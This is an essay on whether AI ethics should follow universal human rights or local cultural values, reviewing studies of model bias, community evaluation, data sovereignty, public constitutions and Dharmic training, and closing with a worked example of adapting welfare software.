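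This limit gives the applicant little protection. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that officials apply rules predictably and to everyone, and a state could apply a law requiring husbands' consent that way. They treat unjust laws as a separate problem. A limit based on human rights would address the applicant's complaint directly.

### Overlapping consensus

The American philosopher John Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus in the 1980s. He argued that people with different religions and philosophies can accept the same political rules, each for their own reasons, even though they will go on disagreeing about the foundations of morality. In the 1990s the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor applied a similar idea to human rights and called it an "unforced consensus". His main example was a group of Thai Buddhist reformers who supported democracy and human rights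 because of their commitment to non-violence, without adopting Western ideas about the individual.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, brought the idea to AI in 2020. He argued that developers need a fair process for choosing which values to build into AI because people's moral beliefs vary so much, according to a paper he co-wrote with Prabhakaran and others. One promising approach is to look for values that many belief systems already support. The paper proposes human rights, citing evidence of support for them in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought.

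In the loan case, a liberal could reject the bank's rule because it restricts the applicant's freedom. A Muslim could reject it because Islamic law lets a married woman own and manage property, a right that English law denied to most wives until 1882. Someone who follows Metz could object that a husband's veto subordinates his wife. Other members of each tradition would defend the rule, so supporters of a consensus have to win arguments within traditions as well as between them.

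Rawls distinguished this kind of agreement from a truce, which each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Coeckelbergh suggests something like a truce as a fallback for AI, in which governments could accept a few minimal rules out of fear of conflict, without agreeing on morality. Such a truce might be easier to reach, but a government that gained a large advantage in AI would have less reason to keep it.

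Agreement across traditions doesn't make a rule right. Three centuries ago, defenders of slavery could have found support in many traditions. An overlapping consensus is therefore better evidence that people will accept a rule than that it is just.

### What disagreement proves

Relativists often start from the fact that cultures disagree. *Glocalization of bioethics* recounts a reply by the philosopher James Rachels, who compared a people who ate their dead with one that did not. Both wanted to show respect for the dead and differed only in how they did it. The paper concludes that every culture makes room for values such as honesty and compassion, so nobody needs to negotiate over them. This conclusion is too strong, because almost any culture can be said to hold a value if it is defined vaguely enough. It is more useful to ask whether a disagreement would remain if both sides had the same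 information and lived in the same conditions.

Much of the disagreement about whether powerful AI threatens humanity would probably disappear if researchers settled the facts, since few people in any culture want humanity to die out. Younas argues that the fear is largely Western, because other traditions describe powerful beings whose arrival tests or renews the world. His examples include the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, and the Dajjal, a great deceiver, though the Dajjal fits his argument less well because he is a figure to fear. But whether people could lose control of an AI system is a question of fact, and religious stories provide little evidence either way.

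Other disagreements come from people's circumstances. In *Lost in Translation*, an expert from Ghana said that technology companies prefer to work with communities that already have smartphones, electricity and fast internet. Experts in that study tended to define fairness as access to AI, and a Norwegian without electricity might well define it that way too.

A third disagreement is harder to resolve. Suppose customers ask a phone company for an AI assistant that tells a husband where his wife is. If they are worried about crime, the company could offer a service that tracks both spouses and lets either one switch it off. Some customers may still insist that a husband is entitled to know, whether or not his wife agrees. Better crime statistics won't change their minds, because they think her consent matters less than his.

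Different circumstances can justify different rules without any appeal to relativism. A universal principle might require employers to test hiring software for bias against groups that suffer discrimination locally, which would mean testing for caste bias in India and racial bias in the United States. The tracking service raises the main question, which is whether two opposed standards can both be right. The fact that people continue to disagree doesn't answer it.

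### Culture as an excuse

Governments can also invoke culture to avoid criticism. In the early 1990s, several Asian leaders argued that "Asian values" ranked order and community above individual freedom. The best-known was Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore. At the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna in 1993, Singapore's foreign minister warned against using universalism to hide "the reality of diversity". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that individuals must put the state's rights before their own. The conference's final declaration acknowledged regional differences but required states to protect all human rights, whatever their cultural systems.

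The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1997) answered these leaders in *Human Rights and Asian Values*. Lee had also argued that authoritarian government helps economic growth. Sen replied that this argument rested on selected cases, such as Singapore and South Korea, and ignored Botswana, a democracy with one of the world's fastest-growing economies. Studies of many countries found no clear relation between political rights and growth. The policies that had helped East Asia, including education, land reform and openness to trade, did not require an authoritarian state.

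Sen then questioned whether the values were especially Asian. Asia has about 60% of the world's people, and they have never agreed on a single set of values. Confucius advised a follower to tell a ruler the truth even if it offended him. His reply about the stolen sheep shows that loyalty to family can conflict with obedience to the state, both of which defenders of Asian values recommended.

Sen also divided the modern ideal of liberty into two parts: that freedom is valuable, and that everyone should have it equally. Aristotle accepted the first but excluded women and slaves. Kautilya, an Indian writer of about the same period, similarly valued freedom for the upper classes. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka called for tolerance towards everyone. Neither Europe nor Asia had the complete modern ideal before the Enlightenment, so it is misleading to call it an ancient Western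 idea.

These examples refute the claim that freedom is foreign to Asia, but they are weaker evidence of how common the idea was, since they come mainly from rulers and their advisers. Sen's last point does not depend on these examples, since a Singaporean dissident would have a case for free speech even if no Asian philosopher had praised it. The people whose rights the leaders disputed were themselves Asian, and Western guilt over colonialism does not weaken their claims.

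Pak-Hang Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) applies this problem to AI and identifies two excuses. A government can claim that its culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that its culture holds a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. The first claim is partly factual and can become outdated, as the change in Thai attitudes shows. The second may be true of most citizens without justifying surveillance of those who object.

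*A preliminary consequential evaluation of the roles of cultures in human rights* argues that even if philosophers such as Metz describe Ubuntu and Confucian values correctly, their descriptions do not justify their conclusions about rights. It argues for judging rights by their consequences instead. This helps with questions such as whether sharing medical data saves lives, but someone still has to decide how much loss of privacy is acceptable to save a life.

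Wong criticizes supporters of human rights in AI for neglecting culture, and argues that a human rights approach needs cultural values for philosophical and practical reasons. Applying a right to privacy, for example, requires distinguishing an intruder from a relative with a legitimate interest, and people draw that line differently. In *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) connect AI with rights to culture and development that human rights law already contains. A government that suppresses a minority's language in the name of national culture may therefore violate a cultural right.

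### The power behind universal standards

Critics of universalism make the opposite charge, that powerful countries present their own standards as everyone's. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) base their version on "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They compare today's governments and technology companies to imperial capitals, which could set the rules for places that had little say in them. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they felt it did not represent their interests.

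Mohamed and colleagues also accuse companies of "ethics dumping", or doing abroad what stricter rules or public opinion would prevent at home. They report that the British firm Cambridge Analytica tested election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there, and planned to use them later in Britain and the United States. Only the Nigerian case fits that order, since the Kenyan vote came after the Brexit referendum and the American election of 2016. The weaker protection is still a good reason to object to the tests in both countries.

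That objection depends on a universal standard under which Kenyans and Britons have an equal claim to protection. If Kenyan voters deserved only the protection that Kenyan law gave them, Cambridge Analytica did nothing wrong by choosing a country with weaker rules. The three governments at the G20 disputed who had written the rules and who would benefit, but this did not commit them to a different morality. The decolonial critique is therefore more convincing as an argument for sharing power over common standards than as an argument against having them.

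Some critics object to the standards because they came from the West. *Whose responsibility?* reviews African scholarship that presents fairness, transparency and privacy as products of Western, individualist thought. But a principle's origin does not determine who can use it. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that anti-colonial movements invoked human rights against Western powers, and that people from the Global South helped build the institutions that enforce those rights.

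The selective use of human rights is a more serious problem. Coeckelbergh observes that the United States and the EU talk about human rights as part of their competition with China. Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that none of the three has AI rules that genuinely serve human rights. If he is right, Western governments also fall short of the standard, and the remedy for hypocrisy is to apply the standard to everyone.

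Coeckelbergh favours an open-ended dialogue between cultures, in which people find common ground as they go, but he doubts that nationalist governments will take part. As an example of what participants would discuss, he contrasts individual privacy in Europe with collective harmony in East Asia. Participants who began from this contrast would first have to correct it, because China and South Korea both give individuals legal rights against automated decisions.

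### Who speaks for a culture

Choosing participants for a dialogue is also difficult, because every candidate has a weakness. Governments may be defending their own power, elders may exclude women and the young, and the experts who attend conferences are seldom typical. Mohamed and colleagues warn critics like themselves against "speaking for the oppressed". In 1993, shortly before Asian governments issued their own declaration in Bangkok, more than 100 Asian non-governmental organizations met there and affirmed that human rights were universal and rooted in many cultures. They also rejected cultural practices that violated women's rights.

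A survey can reveal such dissent, but averaging the answers hides it. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that only 23% of respondents in Tajikistan said a man is never justified in beating his wife. A chatbot that adopted the majority view as "Tajik values" would side against this minority, who are just as Tajikistani as the rest, and against wives who had good reason not to answer honestly.

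Outsiders can misuse dissent too. Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain until 1907, condemned the way Egyptian men treated women, then led a campaign against votes for women in Britain. Misusing an argument doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to ask what Egyptian women themselves wanted.

Whether a spokesperson may make a decision for a community should depend on whom it would harm. A community can reasonably let its elected leaders decide whether a company may train AI on its traditional songs. It has a much weaker claim to decide that a bank may refuse loans to married women. A woman who is refused a loan can object on her own behalf, and her objection remains valid even if her neighbours disagree.

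### Testing models against human rights

Zhou and colleagues tested whether making AI less Western could make it worse at respecting human rights. They gave five language models questions from the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those of people in 66 countries. For each model, they ranked the countries by how closely their answers matched the model's, then calculated how strongly that ranking correlated with five others, which ranked the countries by how Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) they are.

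For the second part, three language models checked every answer against the Universal Declaration and charters from South-East Asia (ASEAN), the Arab states and Africa. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models flagged it as violating an article. The first results column shows the average of the five correlations, and the others show the share of answers that violated each document.

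| | Match with WEIRD countries | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, Qwen and BLOOM, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. These figures are the percentage-point gaps between the two models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. But Qwen's rate was only 0.1 points higher than that of GPT-3.5, which was at least as WEIRD as GPT-4.

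On average, the three more WEIRD models violated the Universal Declaration in 13.5% of answers and the other two in 14.8%. This gap is less than half the difference between GPT-4 and Llama-3, which were about equally WEIRD. Under the ASEAN declaration, the two less WEIRD models had the lower violation rate. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and these results hardly suggest one. Differences in training could also explain GPT-4's low rates, since OpenAI had worked hard to stop it from giving offensive answers.

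Using models to judge the answers adds further uncertainty. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, with an expert to settle disagreements, and found the models' verdicts 91% accurate. But if about 14% of answers were violations, a judge that never reported a violation would have been 86% accurate.

Some of the verdicts are also strange. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. But the answer is true in some countries, and reporting an abuse doesn't violate anyone's rights. The judges also found that BLOOM and Qwen violated the right to property by calling theft "somewhat justifiable", although many moral traditions would excuse a starving person who stole bread.

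Even with perfect judges, the test would depend on human rights being the right standard. A relativist would object that this judges one culture by another's standards. The regional charters partly answer this objection, because governments in those regions wrote them, and the African charter includes duties to family and community as well as rights. But governments may not represent their peoples' views. The study also treats an opinion as a rights violation, even though the Universal Declaration protects the freedom to hold opinions. It would be more accurate to say that some answers conflict with the values behind the rights.

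With that correction, the individual answers are more informative than the totals. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM, the most and least WEIRD of the five models, both gave answers agreeing that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is "all the time". A developer who accepts equal rights for women has the same reason to correct both models, regardless of which culture the answer came from.

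## Methods for bringing other frameworks into AI research and design

Anyone who wants an AI system to reflect more than one society's values has to find out what other people want and let their answers influence the system. Researchers have tried this when choosing what to test for, judging a system's output, collecting data and training a model. The company or research team that started the project has usually kept the final decision.

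### Choosing which groups and harms to test for

Sambasivan and colleagues recommended testing AI in India for bias by caste, religion and other local categories. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, tried this on language-processing software. The team, all from Google, first listed the social divisions that matter in India. Some, such as caste and regional identity, are specific to the country. Others, such as religion, matter in many places but take a local form. Christians, for example, are a small minority in India. The researchers then looked for signs of these groups in text, including names and features of Indian English.

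Next, they took sentences from Indian news and magazine articles, swapped the name of one group for another, and ran each version through a common model that rates text as positive or negative. For instance, they replaced "Gujarati people love food" with "Kashmiri people love food", which should hardly change the score. The model's scores fell for "Dalit", "Muslim" and, more surprisingly, "Hindu", and rose for "Jain" and "Christian".

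The most useful result came from personal names. Bhatt and colleagues measured how strongly two language models linked names with gendered words. MuRIL, the model trained on more Indian data, seemed less biased than the other when they tested 300 American names, but a test with 300 Indian names showed that it had learned more stereotypes about those, so an auditor with only the American list would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

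The team also paid six Indian annotators to judge whether society widely holds certain stereotypes, such as that people from Bihar are labourers. Of 3,852 pairings of a group with a word, 67 were recognized as stereotypes by at least three annotators. The researchers tried to collect similar data on gender identity and on caste, the division that foreign tests most often miss, but could not get reliable results, possibly because the annotators knew too little about the groups concerned. Recruiting Dalit annotators might have helped with caste. All the data were in English, and the researchers did not change any model.

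### Asking communities to judge the output

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, gave local people more say in deciding what counts as a fault. The researchers, also from Google, recruited 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well and paid each the local equivalent of $300. Participants first met in groups to discuss good and bad portrayals of their cultures, then suggested descriptions for image-generating models. The researchers turned these into 120 prompts and ran each through two of four models. At a second meeting, each participant reviewed the images from four or five prompts.

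Some images missed the subject entirely. An image of *Heer Ranjha*, a love story from rural Punjab, showed only a man dressed like a king. Others depicted the whole region as India. For example, images of Bangladesh's war of independence showed men in turbans who looked to one participant like Indian soldiers. Still others repeated stereotypes, such as showing the historic city of Peshawar as a dusty street with a few rickshaws.

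The study's findings depended on who took part. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis complained about the Indian default more forcefully than Indians did. A Dalit academic noticed that pictures of a Dalit family celebrating Diwali showed upper-caste customs, and participants from other castes did not describe such problems in the same depth. Participants had to speak English, and 17 of the 36 were academic researchers, so the study probably missed other faults.

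Participants could identify a fault but could not require anyone to fix it. Qadri and colleagues chose which images to show, so they call the study "community-centered rather than participatory". One participant wondered whether opting out of AI altogether would be better, but the study could not give her community that choice. Such consultation is still useful to a company that wants to improve its model. To give participants some power, the company could promise in advance to answer each complaint publicly, or let participants delay a release.

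### Controlling the data

A community has more influence if it controls something that developers need, such as data. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Scientists already had the FAIR principles for making data easy to find and reuse. CARE adds principles on who benefits from the data and who may refuse access.

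Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand that belongs to five tribes, shows how this can work. It wanted software to transcribe decades of recordings of Māori speakers, so in 2018 it asked the public to read phrases aloud. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to train a model that transcribed Māori with 86% accuracy.

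Te Hiku holds the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It regards itself as the data's guardian rather than its owner, and gives access only to projects that respect Māori values and benefit Māori people. Of the cases here, this is the clearest example of a community organization both making the final decisions and producing a working system.

But a licence does not bind developers who can get the data elsewhere. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model, released in 2022, on audio from the internet that included more than 1,000 hours of Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected publicly, but they could not withdraw recordings they did not control.

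Community projects also depend on people's labour. The volunteers who read phrases for Te Hiku were helping an organization that belongs to their own tribes, but a foreign company's request for the same free work would be harder to defend. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies already rely on badly paid workers in the Global South to label data. The paper calls for affected groups to help define fairness, rather than only annotate examples for others.

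Barcomb and colleagues also identify a conflict between transparency and a community's control over its knowledge, two goals that reformers often support together. A fairness test may require full transparency, but a community may not want to disclose knowledge it owns. One solution is for a trusted member of the community to run the test and publish only the results, although outsiders would then have to trust that person.

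### Collecting preferences from many countries

Focus groups and local projects reach few people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their values, then started conversations with language models, often about controversial subjects. Up to four of 21 models answered the first message, the participant rated each answer, and the conversation continued with the model whose answer they preferred. This produced 8,011 conversations, each linked to a profile of the participant.

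Models' rankings varied by region. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this variation may be chance, because random samples of 100 people also ranked the models quite differently.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the American sample as a whole tended to be slightly better off than when 100 representative Americans chose, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore have a reason to leave minorities out. No model pleased everybody. When Americans saw the most popular model with three others picked at random, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

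All the conversations were in English, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Kirk and colleagues compared existing models without training a new one, so any effect depends on which developers use the data and what they do with it.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, surveys people about AI every other month in its Global Dialogues. Participants answer questions through an AI-assisted interface that also asks for their reasons. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* describes seven rounds, which involved more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In the 2025 results, 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make AI. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes an eighth round, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries were asked what economic future they want from AI.

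These findings could inform a government or a company, but the report on the first seven rounds mentions no model that changed as a result. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* says that "usable leverage remains limited" over AI. The organization has also built Weval, a tool that lets anyone contribute to tests of AI systems. Developers can ignore a bad result, though doing so is more embarrassing when the result is public.

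### Writing a model's principles by vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did use public opinion to train a model. It adapted Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers using a written list of principles, the "constitution", and training then favours the better answers. In this project, the public wrote the list. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults who already knew something about generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, which left 275.

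To keep a majority from simply outvoting everyone else, they used software that sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which set the minimum score at about 0.72. In the invented examples below, group A has 70% of the participants.

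| Support in A | Support in B | Overall support | Consensus | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 93.5% | 0.86 | Yes |
| 95% | 60% | 84.5% | 0.57 | No |
| 60% | 95% | 70.5% | 0.57 | No |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly true, since the smaller group can block a statement that most people like (second row). But the larger group can also block a protection that the smaller one strongly wants (third row), and a minority too small to form its own voting group has no veto.

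The formula would be harder to use worldwide. With five groups, a statement supported by 90% of each would score only 0.59, so a global vote might select little except platitudes. Moral traditions are supposed to differ most on questions such as whether AI should put the common good above individual preferences. Even in the American vote, neither a rule that it should nor the opposite rule won agreement across the groups.

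The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard American test, with the largest improvement on disability, and the two models did about equally well at language and mathematics. The public-constitution model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion, which may mean that people want a chatbot to be impartial even when they themselves are not.

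The vote did not help people outside the United States. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer societies, while the public's had none. Participants could have included one, since the researchers' opening examples contained "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives". A more democratic process can therefore make a model reflect one country's views more closely, because only the people who vote have a say.

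It is also uncertain how closely the model followed its new rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models obey specific principles, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this. The researchers decided which proposals to remove and how to combine the rest, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result. In 2024 the company said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research to the constitution of Claude 3, a commercial model.

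### Training a model on Dharmic principles

A developer could instead start from a moral tradition. In *ArGen*, Madan (2025) trained a medical chatbot on principles from Dharmic ethics, which draws on Indian texts such as the *Bhagavad Gita*. Madan interpreted *ahimsa*, or non-harm, as avoiding dangerous advice and referring people to doctors when necessary. *Dharma*, or duty, meant staying within the chatbot's role, in practice by discussing only medical topics.

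The chatbot was a small version of Meta's Llama with a billion parameters. It wrote six answers to each of about 6,000 artificial questions, and Google's Gemini scored the answers. The basic reward was

0.4 × ahimsa + 0.3 × dharma + 0.3 × helpfulness

and the program reduced or cancelled it when an answer strayed off topic. Training then made the better answers more likely. Madan tested the result on 100 difficult questions, with a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge.

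| Average score (0 to 1) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Dharma | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Ahimsa | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Helpfulness | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The share of answers that strayed too far from medicine fell from 34% to 4%. The drop is large, but it is weak evidence about Dharmic ethics. In one example, a user mentions a persistent cough and asks about a phone plan, and the trained model discusses the cough and declines to advise on the plan. A hospital in any moral tradition might want that. The test did not require the kind of reasoning found in the *Gita*, where the god Krishna appeals to dharma to persuade a warrior to fight his own relatives, because fighting is a warrior's duty.

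A better test would use cases in which Dharmic and ordinary medical ethics might disagree, such as whether a son should hide a fatal diagnosis from his father. Scholars and believers would have to say what the tradition requires, and they might not agree. Madan acknowledges that the principles reflect one person's interpretation and that anyone building a real product should develop them with the communities concerned. Gemini also had considerable influence, since removing its scores from training lowered the overall result by 5.9%, compared with 1.4% for removing the hand-written penalties.

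### Letting users change a system

Developers could let people adjust a model's values during use instead of fixing them in advance. For *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues asked 12 people who used language models for research to keep diaries of answers that felt wrong. In workshops, the participants then designed ways to respond, including sliders, maps and deliberately not using the AI. The designs were only ideas, and the researchers chose participants for their academic disciplines rather than their cultures.

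Such controls could help someone whose values differ from those of most people in their country. They would not have helped Bismillah Bee, who lost her food card in Telangana, because state officials were the users of the software that rejected her.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Who decided | Evidence of effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local tests (Bhatt and colleagues) | Google researchers | Revealed bias that American names hid | Data on caste unreliable |
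| Community evaluation (Qadri and colleagues) | Google researchers | New faults found; no reported change to a model | Participants could not require repairs |
| Community data control (Te Hiku) | A Māori organization | Working speech recognition | Cannot control copies held elsewhere |
| Individual ratings (Kirk and colleagues) | Whoever uses the data | Showed that sampling affects which model wins | English only; averages can hide minorities |
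| Global Dialogues | Developers and governments | Data on attitudes; no reported change to a model | Nobody has to act on the answers |
| Public constitution (Huang and colleagues) | The researchers and Anthropic | Lower measured bias; one principle adopted in Claude 3 | Americans only; contested values drop out |
| Dharmic training (Madan) | One developer | Far fewer off-topic answers | Did not test distinctively Dharmic judgements |
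| Control during use (Arzberger and colleagues) | Individual users, if anyone builds it | Design ideas only | No help to people who are not users |

Cost is a weak excuse for a large AI company to avoid these methods. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so 1,500 participants would have earned about £15,750 in total. Staff time and translation cost more than that, but still little compared with training a leading model. A ministry in a poor country has a better reason to worry about the expense and may have to combine several of these methods.

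### Adapting a welfare model for a new country

Suppose such a ministry wants to import software that decides which households receive subsidized food. The software estimates poverty from official records, and its foreign developer has tested it for bias by race and sex. The country and its figures are invented.

The ministry should start by consulting people who have lost benefits or failed to get them, because they know about problems that officials never see. It could form a panel of 40, with half chosen by lottery in poor districts and half from groups a lottery might miss, such as herders who move with their animals. It should pay the members, provide interpreters, and hold some meetings without husbands or village leaders. It should also state in writing which decisions the panel makes, including whether a trial may go ahead. Barcomb and colleagues defend a right to refuse AI, but people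 who refuse must not lose food as a result, so caseworkers would have to keep handling applications on paper.

The panel might choose herders, women whose husbands hold the family's documents, and people with very common names as the groups to check. It might not list race. Engineers would then look for signs of these groups in the records and, like Bhatt and colleagues, change one detail at a time. If changing the spelling of a name makes the system treat a poor widow as a car owner, they have found the kind of error that harmed Bee.

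**Which metric.** Equal opportunity fits best here because it compares approval rates among eligible households only. Equal number and demographic parity make little sense, because a poorer group should receive more help. Suppose that 80,000 settled households and 5,000 herding households are eligible, and the software approves 95% of the settled households and 70% of the herding households. The overall approval rate is 93.5%, which looks good even though 30% of eligible herding households get nothing.

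The ministry has to visit homes to find this out, because its files don't show which rejected households were eligible. A random sample of 800 eligible households would include only about 47 herding families, so the estimate for herders could easily be wrong by 13 percentage points either way. Sampling 400 from each group would reduce the margin for herders to about 4.5 points at a similar cost.

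The panel may also dispute what "eligible" means. In 2012 Vivi Alatas and colleagues published an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages that compared a statistical formula with villagers' rankings of their neighbours by need. The villagers were somewhat worse at identifying households with low spending, but people were more satisfied with the results, partly because the villagers had a different idea of poverty. The ministry could let the panel help choose the signs of need, then check that the new definition doesn't exclude unpopular families.

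**How to appeal.** Before stopping a household's food, the ministry should explain why in a language the household understands, by voice if necessary, and it should continue the rations until someone has heard the household's case. The official who hears the case must be able to overrule the software, and a court or tribunal should be able to overrule the official. At the rates above, the software would wrongly reject 5,500 eligible households. If a fifth of them appealed, ten officials who each decided five cases a day would need 22 working days. A ministry that can't pay for this shouldn't use the software. The ministry should also publish how often appeals succeed in each group and suspend the software if errors exceed a limit agreed with the panel.

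**When local views conflict with a right.** Suppose most of the panel thinks that women who have left their husbands should not receive food, but the constitution guarantees equal treatment. The ministry should follow the constitution and tell the panel why. If human rights limit what a majority may do to others, the panel can influence how these women receive food but not whether they receive it. The ministry could ask the women privately what would be safe. They might prefer to collect rations at a clinic instead of from the village head.

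Local opinion can also be more generous than the law. For example, the panel might want to include wives from customary marriages that the state doesn't register. The ministry can't ignore the statute, but it can check whether the law allows another proof of need, pay for emergency help from a separate fund, and ask parliament to change the rule. Neither the panel nor the developer should settle the question by changing the model without disclosing it, because an applicant could not then find out who made the decision or challenge it.
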